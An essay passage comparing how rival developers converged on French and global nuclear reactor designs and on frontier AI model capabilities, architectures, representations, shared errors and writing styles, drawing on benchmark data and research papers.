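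*Political Designs* (Hecht, 2019) describes how France chose a reactor design. In 1951 the steering committee of its atomic energy commission, the CEA, decided to build a full-scale reactor. France had plenty of natural uranium, but no one would sell it enriched uranium, and an enrichment plant would take years to build. Natural-uranium reactors could also make plutonium for a bomb. Most of the committee had this in mind, although no French government had decided to build one. The committee chose graphite over heavy water because French firms already made graphite. One engineer suggested to Hecht that politics also played a part, because many of the heavy-water specialists were Communists and some committee members wanted to exclude them. This is one man's account, and the official reason seems enough to explain the choice.

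The CEA and the state electricity utility, EDF, then built quite different reactors based on the same general design, which used natural uranium, graphite and carbon dioxide gas.

| | G2, for the CEA | EDF1, for EDF |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Plutonium | Electricity |
| Refuelling | While running | While stopped |
| Fuel channels | Horizontal | Vertical |
| Pressure vessel | Prestressed concrete | Steel |
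| Gas pressure | 15 bars | 25 bars |
| Heat exchangers | Outside the reactor building | Beside the core |
| Suppliers | Firms the CEA picked, whatever the cost | Firms that won competitive bids |

Many of these differences follow from each reactor's purpose. If fuel stays in a reactor too long, it builds up unwanted forms of plutonium, which could make a bomb explode unpredictably. The CEA therefore wanted each piece of fuel out within 250 days. G2 held up to 33,600 pieces, and stopping the reactor to change them would have taken too much time, so the CEA accepted a loading machine encased in 56 tons of metal and concrete. EDF wanted to get as much heat as possible from each piece and had no use for such a machine.

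Hecht concludes that there was "no single best way" to build these reactors. By the mid-1960s, when EDF's engineers designed EDF4, they had found ways to make both concrete vessels and refuelling during operation suit a power station. At least two rows of the table therefore did not follow from purpose alone, so a determinist could not explain them just by arguing that there may have been one best way to make plutonium and another to make electricity. Hecht reports that in the 1950s EDF's engineers often simply assumed that their solutions had to differ from the CEA's.

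### The change to light water

EDF began to lose faith in gas-graphite reactors in the mid-1960s, when the American company Westinghouse was promoting its pressurised water reactor abroad. A committee spent two years examining American plants, and EDF concluded that the design would be 20 to 30 per cent cheaper even after paying for enriched fuel, according to Works in Progress' *Liberté, égalité, radioactivité* (2025). The CEA disputed the figures, and President Charles de Gaulle wanted a French design. EDF began building two American-type reactors in 1970, after de Gaulle left office, and the government formally ended the gas-graphite programme in 1972.

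People at the time connected the change with a 1969 accident at the Saint-Laurent gas-graphite plant, but Hecht told the Luxembourg magazine forum (2015) that EDF had already made its decision. The CEA itself also had experience with light water. According to *The technological priorities of French nuclear power*, in Reflets de la physique, it built a prototype light-water submarine reactor directly inspired by the American submarine *Nautilus*, and the United States agreed in 1957 to supply the fuel. Access to enriched uranium, one of the main constraints in 1951, was no longer the same constraint by 1970.

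The French then built the American design in their own way, which Hecht's *The Radiance of France* (1998) treats as making it French. EDF ordered 16 reactors in 1974, kept control of the engineering and allowed very few changes within a series. Works in Progress reports that French reactors in the 1970s cost, before interest, a third to a half of what new American ones had come to cost. In the United States, many separate utilities ordered their own plants and faced court challenges that French law hardly allowed. As with generators in London and Berlin, the same machine became part of quite different systems.

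### Why light water won elsewhere

In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate. Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water* attributes their loss to light-water reactors largely to causes outside the technology, following the economist Robin Cowan's 1990 paper *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in*. In Cowan's account, the United States Navy chose light water for submarines because such reactors are compact, and that experience gave the design a lead when the government wanted a civilian power station quickly. American subsidies then helped to sell light-water reactors in Europe, and in the mid-1960s the manufacturers sold complete plants at a loss to win orders. With each plant, engineers gained experience of light water that they did not gain of rival designs.

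A reactor's small size matters much more in a submarine than on land, so this account convincingly explains how the design got ahead for reasons irrelevant to most later buyers. It is weaker evidence that another design would have been better, because nobody built the other types in comparable numbers and we don't know how cheap they would have become.

The Soviet Union and Sweden developed light-water reactors without American licences, which suggests that the design had merit. Soviet engineers used hexagonal fuel bundles instead of square ones, and they installed the steam generators horizontally. But they knew about American reactors. They also built many reactors with graphite moderators, so the light-water design was not the only one physically possible.

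The World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements* counts 443 operable reactors, based mainly on International Atomic Energy Agency records.

| Reactor type | Share of reactors |
|---|---|
| Pressurised light water | 70 per cent |
| Boiling light water | 14 per cent |
| Heavy water | 11 per cent |
| Graphite, cooled by gas or water | 4 per cent |
| Other | 1 per cent |

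According to GRS, a German reactor-safety organisation, the IAEA's records include 23 reactors that have been idle for years, 19 of them in Japan. Leaving them out raises the pressurised-water share by a few points and lowers the boiling-water share, but the two light-water types together still make up about five-sixths of the total. Britain is the main exception among the early nuclear countries. Eight of its nine reactors are cooled by gas and moderated by graphite, according to the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Performance Report 2025* (2025).

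Canada developed a competing design, the CANDU. Its scientists had worked on heavy water during the Second World War, and the country had natural uranium but no enrichment plant. Canadian factories also could not make the huge steel vessels that light-water reactors need, so engineers put the fuel in hundreds of small pressure tubes. Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* quotes a history by Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, who judged that the CANDU was the only remaining potential competitor to light water by the end of 1975. Canada went on to sell it to several countries, including South Korea and Romania.

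### Bounded contingency

Bounded contingency is the position that physics and existing knowledge limit the options, while history and institutions determine which are adopted. It fits both the grids and the reactors, but this is weak evidence for it, because a position compatible with both 10 frequencies in one city and two in the whole world would probably be compatible with any other number.

Bounded contingency becomes testable if someone states the limits in advance. Natural uranium can't sustain a chain reaction in ordinary ("light") water, so countries without enriched uranium should choose graphite or heavy water. In the 1950s France, Canada and Sweden all did. Once they could buy enriched uranium, France and Sweden changed to light water and Canada didn't. Bounded contingency gives no reason to expect either choice. It can predict which options are open, but it can mostly only describe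 afterwards which one a country chose.

These histories suggest a more specific rule: features exposed to physics or international trade converge, while those that depend on law and ownership persist. Alternating current, the French reactors and the private American utilities all fit this rule, and so does India. Canada ended nuclear cooperation with India after it tested a bomb in 1974, and other suppliers largely shut India out for decades. Indian engineers kept developing the Canadian heavy-water design, and the World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* lists a new reactor of this type, Rajasthan 7, from March 2025.

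Frequency is hard to reconcile with the rule, because manufacturers sell generators and motors all over the world, yet 50 and 60 hertz have coexisted for more than a century. British ownership is hard to reconcile with it for the opposite reason. The government nationalised the power stations in 1948 and sold most of them from 1990. Neither change required replacing any machines, and the frequency stayed at 50 hertz throughout.

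The amount that has to change at once seems to matter more than whether law or trade is involved. France could connect a light-water reactor to the same grid as its gas-graphite ones because customers can't tell which reactor their electricity came from. To change frequency, a country has to convert every generator on the grid and many of its customers' motors. This is possible on a small scale, as when engineers building Britain's national grid converted Merz's system in north-east England from 40 to 50 hertz. If so, countries should converge sooner on technologies they can replace one unit at a time than on those they must replace all together.

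I expect the revised rule to do better on new cases, but it was based on these ones, and the CANDU still doesn't fit it well. Canadian utilities could have replaced their reactors one at a time with light-water reactors, which were sold worldwide, but for half a century they didn't. They had trained staff, domestic suppliers and a working design that let them avoid buying enriched fuel. The same database now lists a light-water reactor under construction at Darlington in Ontario, beside four CANDUs. If Canada's next large reactors also use light water, its heavy-water programme will look more like a very long delay in adopting the common design than a permanent national style.

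## When rival AI developers reached the same capabilities

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, and for almost a year no other company had a better one. Since then, rivals have usually caught up with the best model within months, and occasionally within weeks. These frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time, have known release dates, and outsiders give them the same tests, so their record is much more precise than that of turbines or bicycles.

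With such a record, we can measure the capability lag, the time between the first developer reaching a level of performance and another matching it. As with earlier inventions, if the second developer didn't depend on the first, the lag is roughly how much later the capability would have arrived without the first.

### One scale for many tests

Any single test soon becomes useless for comparing models, because the best ones get nearly everything right. The research organisation Epoch AI therefore combines more than 50 tests, known as benchmarks, into its Epoch Capabilities Index. Most models have taken only some of the tests. But if models A and B took one benchmark and models B and C took another, B's two scores connect A with C. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out the method, which estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together. The expected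 score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise with capability.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and an s of 0.2. A model with a capability of 130 should score about 12 per cent, a model at 140 should score 50 per cent, and one at 150 should score 88 per cent. Models at 170 and 180 would both score over 99 per cent, so we would need a harder benchmark to distinguish them.

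The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. Scores also change when Epoch adds data or revises its method. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes one such revision, made to estimate uncertainty better. These changes can erase small leads. In Epoch's data from late May 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, high enough to have taken the lead that February. By early July its score was 155.1, and the data no longer showed it ever taking the lead.

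### Who led, and for how long

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models from then until June 2026, which led for a median of about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says the lead changed hands 17 times, but often one OpenAI model replaced another. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 together led for 194 days, from September 2024 to March 2025, and four more OpenAI models led from April to November 2025. The data dashboard Globaia counts only 12 changes of lead between companies, over a period that runs to November 2026.

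The three largest American developers were still close together that autumn. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, according to a summary on *Jaeho Lee*, Epoch AI's page for one researcher's work. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174. If the scores are on the same version of the scale, Anthropic had moved 8 points past Astra in about two months. The index had been rising by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, so that lead was equal to nearly seven months' progress. OpenAI and Google answered with new flagships on 17 and 18 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

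The time another company took to match OpenAI is a more useful measure of whether OpenAI was replaceable. It took 352 days for GPT-4, 98 days for o1 and 103 days for GPT-5, and Google was the first to match the last two. If OpenAI had released nothing and its rivals had done exactly what they did, GPT-4's level of performance would have arrived almost a year later and GPT-5's about three months later. But the rivals might have been slower without OpenAI's example, or faster if they had been able to hire its researchers.

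### How far behind the others were

Epoch's July data also show how far individual developers lagged in the first half of 2026. The table compares each model with the first one to score at least as high.

| Developer and model | Released | Score | First model to score as high | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 155.1 | GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 2 weeks |
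| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 161.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 23 April 2026 | 7 weeks |
| Meta, Muse Spark | 8 April | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 4 months |
| Moonshot AI, Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.4 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5 months |
| Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | 16 June | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 7 months |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 Beta | 17 April | 148.9 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 at the latest | at least 8 months |

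These lags are rough, because Epoch's range of uncertainty for Muse Spark alone runs from 151 to 162. Still, they vary widely. Google and Anthropic were weeks behind, while xAI, a rich American company, was further behind than two Chinese developers. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14.

Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.2 are open-weight models, meaning their developers have published the trained parameters for anyone to run. Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models lagged the overall leader by about three months on average up to October 2025. It put the lag at four months for January to May 2026.

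Both figures are probably too low. In the 2026 study, Epoch resampled its benchmark scores many times and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the earlier leader in at least 5 per cent of the samples. Under that rule, noisier data make the lag look shorter. When Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag grew from four months to six. The average gap was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

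The lag also depends on the index. GLM-5.2 was seven months behind on Epoch's index. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applied much the same rule to the Artificial Analysis index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a model only 3.4 months older.

Estimates of the gap in cyber attack skills also disagree. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute judged GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro similar to closed models released four to seven months earlier. It had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, beat the best public American models on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind across a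 broader set of cyber benchmarks.

One explanation is that developers train with public benchmarks in mind. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. The private results may exaggerate the gap somewhat, since testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, which may run them less well than the developers would.

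### Step-by-step reasoning

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a problem in a long series of written steps before it answers. OpenAI had trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Other developers released similar models within six months.

| Model | Developer | Public from | Days after o1-preview |
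|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | 20 November 2024 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 19 December 2024 | 98 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi k1.5 | Moonshot AI | 20 January 2025 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February 2025 | 165 |

OpenAI had disclosed in September that it used reinforcement learning, and had published graphs showing that accuracy rose with both more training and more time spent reasoning. It also published a few complete examples of the model's reasoning, but it hid the reasoning from ordinary users and did not explain the training. As with the atomic bomb after Hiroshima, rivals now knew that such a model could be built, and they also knew roughly how. They already had some of the necessary techniques. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek had published the training algorithm it later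 used for R1.

DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 are the closest thing to a multiple in this history. Both teams mostly rewarded their models for correct final answers. Neither used the more elaborate methods, such as searching through a tree of possible steps, that many outsiders suspected OpenAI of using. The two came out on the same day, so neither team could have worked from the other's paper, though both could have learned from o1. On a 2024 American mathematics contest, the developers reported scores of 79.8 per cent for R1 and 77.5 per cent for Kimi k1.5, against 79.2 per cent for o1.

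R1 looks weaker on other measures. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* tested models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It called R1 the first really capable open reasoning model but found that it had not fully caught up. On the same tasks, open-weight models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, unlike GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. That is surely an exaggeration, but a model can match another on a mathematics contest long before customers consider it a substitute.

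Google's lag also depends on what one counts. After 98 days it had a model that reasoned in steps, but it took 194 days to overtake OpenAI's reasoning models on Epoch's index.

### Gold medals in mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives secondary-school students six problems worth seven points each. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems scored 28, one point short of a gold medal, after people had translated the problems into a formal language. The 2025 exam took place on 15 and 16 July. On 19 July OpenAI announced that former medallists had graded an experimental model's answers and given it 35 points, exactly enough for gold. On 21 July Google DeepMind announced that the olympiad's own graders had given its model the same score. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary language, and both failed on the sixth problem.

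OpenAI's announcement and its model's solutions were public for two days before Google announced its own result, but Google could hardly have trained a model in that time. The lag reflects when the companies chose to announce, since Google had waited for the official grading. Such a short gap is good evidence that neither company needed to see the other's result.

Their results are weaker evidence that the two companies reached this level at the same time, because the exam happens only once a year. A company whose model was good enough in January would have had to wait until July to prove it on new problems. It could have tried old ones, but their solutions were probably in the model's training data. The companies could easily have reached this level several months apart.

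By November 2026, AI developers were publishing proofs that solved open problems. In *AI #196*, the newsletter writer thezvi reported that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and that Google was also producing proofs. This is a commentator's account, and proofs of different theorems are hard to compare. Anthropic and Google have reached the same capability if that capability is defined as proving new theorems, but perhaps not if it is defined as proving the Riemann hypothesis.

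### A simulated network attack

AISI also tests whether a model can carry out a whole cyber attack on a simulated network, which requires linking many steps without help. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete one of these simulations and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 the second. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, two or three weeks later.

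In between, the public could learn that Mythos Preview had succeeded, but not how Anthropic had trained it. OpenAI must have done nearly all the work on GPT-5.5 before then, because training and testing a large model takes months. AISI concluded that the recent gains in cyber skills were not limited to one family of models. This seems right, and the timing makes it a stronger case than o1 and R1, where the second developer had four months to react.

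A pass mark like this can make two models look more alike than they are, since one may finish the simulation far more often than the other. The result also doesn't extend to every developer. Kimi K3 was far behind the leading American models when AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it on 41 flaws in part of the Chrome browser, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI had already judged GLM-5.2 to be probably the best open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models.

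### Release dates and missing developers

Companies often have a capability long before they release it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before the public saw it. It announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 but released it on 16 April 2025. By release dates, o1 led for 98 days before Google overtook it. If o3 had counted from its announcement, o1 would have led for three days and Google would not have led at all that spring. (The o3 that OpenAI released was not quite the one it had demonstrated, so the fairest date is probably somewhere in between.)

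Open-weight developers also hold models back. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's cyber scores but released its weights only after two weeks of testing with security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If leading developers hold models back longer than followers do, release dates make the followers' lag in capabilities look shorter than it is.

Shared benchmarks can have the same effect, because they measure only what every developer is trying to improve. Overall scores also hide differences between models. In September 2026 Astra was 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but 3 points behind on software engineering. Some abilities may also have no adequate test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

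The record also leaves out developers who gave up. Inflection AI released a large model in June 2023 and lost most of its staff to Microsoft the following March. The Chinese company 01.AI stopped training very large models. Both would now lag by years, but their lags don't lengthen Epoch's average for open-weight models, which uses only the best such model on each day.

Measuring the lag by the fastest follower alone makes it depend on how many followers there are. Suppose each follower is equally likely to take any length of time up to 24 months to match the leader. A single follower will take 12 months on average, but the fastest of five will take only four, and the fastest of 11 only two. A two-month lag might mean that the capability was easy to reproduce, or that investors had paid 11 companies to try. If ten of them ran out of money, the expected lag would rise to 12 months, even though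 the capability was no harder to reproduce.

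## How alike the resulting AI models are

DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 got almost the same score on a 2024 mathematics contest, but models with similar scores can still differ. Two models that each solve half the problems could solve opposite halves. They could also solve the same problems in different ways, just as Parsons's and Curtis's turbines both drove generators but worked differently. To see how far AI developers have converged, we also have to compare how their models are designed, how they work inside and what mistakes they make.

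### One architecture with many variants

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a design that researchers at Google published in 2017. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a long list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of blocks, each with two main layers. The attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, for example to work out what "it" refers to. The feed-forward layer then processes each token separately. After the last block, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token.

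In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka remarks on how similar DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 4 still are to OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019. The table compares seven of the largest open-weight models of 2026, based on his *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Active for each token | Layers that draw on earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
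| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 1.6 trillion | 3 per cent | 61 compressed attention |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 550 billion | 10 per cent | 48 Mamba, 12 grouped-query |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | 744 billion | 5 per cent | 78 latent attention |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | 975 billion | 4 per cent | 66 grouped-query, 55 of them short-range |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 4 per cent | 69 linear, 24 latent attention |
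| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 1.0 trillion | 4 per cent | 70 grouped-query, 60 of them short-range |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | 816 billion | 5 per cent | 62 grouped-query, 46 of them short-range |

All seven are mixture-of-experts models. Their feed-forward layers consist of many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Muse Spark Open uses 8 of 256 experts per token, and Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896. According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major open-weight model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 has this structure.

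The attention layers differ more. A model stores numbers called keys and values for every token it has read, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. In the original transformer, each of the many parallel attention heads had its own keys and values. In grouped-query attention, several heads share them, and in latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, the model stores a compressed version. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* puts 65 of 101 models in the grouped-query family and 24 in the latent family.

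These choices greatly affect memory use. By the gallery's figures, Tencent's Hy3-preview, which uses grouped-query attention throughout, needs about 86 gigabytes to store the keys and values for a text of 262,144 tokens. GLM-5.2 needs about 25 gigabytes, and Kimi K3 needs about 7 because only 24 of its 93 layers store keys and values for the whole text.

Kimi K3's other layers use linear attention. An ordinary attention layer compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. A linear-attention layer keeps a running summary of fixed size, so each new token takes the same amount of work. Nvidia's models use Mamba layers, a type of state-space layer, which also keep a fixed-size summary. In both designs, the summary can lose details.

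Developers disagreed about whether the saving was worth it. MiniMax returned to regular attention in 2025 because linear attention had done badly on reasoning and multi-turn conversations, according to Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs*. That October, Moonshot released a small model that mixed linear and ordinary attention, and by July 2026 it had scaled the design up to Kimi K3. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* calls K3 by far the biggest open-weight model at the time. In Raschka's count, 22 of the 101 models had linear-attention or similar layers, but only one, the small xLSTM 7B, had no attention at all.

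Diffusion language models are a bigger departure. They start from masked or random text and revise it over several rounds, whereas ordinary models generate one token after another. Google demonstrated an experimental diffusion model in 2025, but late that year the most capable open-weight models still generated tokens in order, according to *Beyond Standard LLMs*.

The models also differ in smaller ways. Attention by itself ignores word order, so most models mark each token's position by rotating its numbers through an angle that depends on its place in the text. Muse Spark Open does this only in its short-range layers, and Kimi K3 doesn't do it at all because its linear-attention layers already read the tokens in order. Developers also rescale the numbers between layers to keep training stable (normalisation). Most use the same formula, but some apply it before each layer, some after, and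 some both.

Much of the similarity between models comes from labs openly borrowing each other's designs. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash, released in August 2026, combines Moonshot's version of linear attention with DeepSeek's latent and sparse attention. In November, Moonshot adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Similarities that come from borrowing are weak evidence that there is only one good way to build a model.

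A more promising case of simultaneous invention comes from the same month. The gallery lists Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini, which runs its middle 12 layers three times, under 20 November, and Z.ai's GLM-5.4, which runs its middle 28 layers twice, under 23 November. Neither team could have copied the other's release in three days. But smaller developers had already published models that reuse layers, so both teams could have got the general idea from those models. The loops also differ in their details, so whether they count as the same invention depends on how specifically they are described.

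The leading closed models are harder to compare because their developers keep most of the design secret. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 confirmed that the model was a transformer and gave almost no other details. The open-weight models that OpenAI published in August 2025 use grouped-query attention with a mix of short-range and full attention layers, much like Meta's models. This suggests OpenAI's engineers work with familiar components, but the company may well have kept its best ideas for the models it sells.

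### What models treat as similar

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that models with different designs represent the world in similar ways, and that the similarity is growing. As vision models and language models get larger, their representations increasingly place the same items close together. Huh and colleagues propose that models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's ideal forms.

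Researchers can compare a vision model with a language model by giving the first 1,000 pictures and the second the 1,000 matching captions, then finding each item's ten nearest neighbours within its own model. They compare neighbours because each model represents its inputs in its own way, so the two models' internal numbers can't be compared one by one. If a picture of a harbour and its caption share three of their ten neighbours, they score 0.3. Random neighbours would give an average of about 0.01. Huh and colleagues' best pairs of vision and language models reached about 0.16, and they left open whether this was strong or weak alignment.

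Part of that score may be an artefact. Gröger and colleagues (2026) retested the claim in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) interprets their results to mean that larger models may look more aligned partly because they leave more room for spurious correlations. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that similarity rises with performance only when researchers measure it by counting shared neighbours. Two models can place the same items close together and still arrange the whole set differently. The evidence therefore supports the modest claim that better models are more alike in which items they represent as similar.

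Even this agreement doesn't establish what the models represent. If every photograph of a wolf also contains snow, one model may group the photographs by wolf and another by snow, yet each photograph will have the same neighbours in both models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* suggests studying how models use their representations in tasks. Testing the two models on a photograph of a wolf on grass could then distinguish them.

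*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align but rejects the Platonic explanation. Its objection is that Huh and colleagues' underlying reality is a set of probabilities, not a representation, so it isn't the kind of thing a representation could converge to. This is partly a quarrel about words, because Huh and colleagues also gave a more concrete version of the idea. In that version, the closeness of two items, a and b, reflects how much more often they occur together than chance would predict:

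log(P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)))

Suppose harbours and boats each appear in 1 per cent of scenes, and appear together in 0.2 per cent. That is 20 times as often as chance would predict, and the formula gives about 3. Any model that learns these frequencies well should put harbours near boats, whatever its design. But models learn the frequencies from pictures people chose to take and sentences people chose to write, so they may be converging on the human record rather than on reality itself.

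Models can also be compared with brains. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that if the hypothesis is right and brains share the same representation, better models should match brain activity more closely. Brains and language models are not independent, however, because the models learn from what people have written.

### Shared mistakes

Shared wrong answers are better evidence that two models are alike than shared right answers, because any two good models will get most of the same questions right. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other by Stanford's Helm project.

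| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 42 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Agreement if wrong answers were random | 13 per cent | 33 per cent |
| Extra agreement if the same company made both | 6.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Extra agreement if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average | 5.0 points | 13.5 points |

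The random baseline is too low, because writers of multiple-choice questions try to make some of the wrong answers tempting. If one of three wrong answers attracts 70 per cent of those who miss a question and the others attract 15 per cent each, two people who miss it independently will choose the same wrong answer 54 per cent of the time. The Helm figure of 60 per cent is not far above that.

Mistakes in the answer key could partly explain why more accurate models agree more, which tempting answers don't explain as easily. Suppose the key is wrong for 3 questions in 100. A model marked wrong on 10 questions may have answered three of them correctly, and other good models will have given the same "wrong" answers. For a model marked wrong on 50 questions, those three are a much smaller share of its errors.

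Two models in the Helm data, one from Google and one from the company Writer, are suspiciously alike. They were both wrong on the same 3,100 or so questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on all but about four. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between them, but it is hard to believe that two separately developed models would match this closely. Shared mistakes can reveal a common origin, just as a fictitious street reveals that a map was copied.

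Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that takes account of how confident the models are. They first calculate the chance that two models would give the same answer if each picked at random according to its own probabilities (c_obs). They then calculate how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree (c_exp). The similarity score is

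(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For example, if two models each give the right answer an average probability of 0.8, and every question has ten options, independent models would agree 64.4 per cent of the time. If these two agree 75 per cent of the time, their similarity score is about 0.3. A score of zero would mean they agree no more often than independent models.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open-weight models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with those in its group that came from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, and harder questions did not account for much of the rise. Excluding pairs from the same developer kept them from comparing a model with models that developer had derived from it, but two developers could still have used the same training data.

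### Metaphors about time

Multiple-choice questions allow only a few answers, so agreement on them may be weak evidence of how alike models' ordinary writing is. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. A separate model turned the answers into lists of numbers and scored their similarity, with 1 for a perfect match.

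The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and both used phrases such as "sleek, without compromising" in advertising copy for the same phone cases. Jiang and colleagues reported that the metaphors about time formed two visible groups, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. They did not claim to know why the models were so similar.

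Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 newer models for the same kind of metaphor about time. About 80 per cent of the 750 answers mentioned a river and 14 per cent a weaver, but others used pickpockets, glaciers and more than thirty further comparisons. Time was among the topics with the least varied answers, out of the twelve they tried.

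Their more serious objection is that two answers to the same request can score high on the similarity scale simply because they share a subject and a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs expressing different ideas scored above 0.8, the level that Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of convergence. Jiang and colleagues' pairs exceeded that level two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Neither team collected answers from people. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett did so for other creative tasks in 2025, and found that models' answers resembled one another much more than people's did, according to Kim and colleagues.

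Developers' models still have recognisable styles, so two chatbots can both compare time to a river and yet be told apart by how they do it. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment, 132 answers offered several metaphors instead of one, and most of these came from only five of the 15 models. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Mingjie Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify which of five chatbots had written a text, and it was right about 97 per cent of the time. It still did much better than chance after another model had rewritten or translated the texts.

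Differences in values are harder to measure. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Maarten Buyl and colleagues asked models to describe thousands of political figures and then rated how favourable the descriptions were. Western and Chinese models favoured different people, and the same model favoured different people in English than in Chinese. Like the study of style, this one covers a single point in time, so it doesn't show whether a developer's models keep their leanings from one generation to the next.

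### The task or the hardware

Separate developers may have built similar models because the task allows only a few good solutions. They may also have chosen whatever ran well on the chips they could buy. Hooker (2020) named this second explanation in *The Hardware Lottery*. In this kind of lock-in, an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

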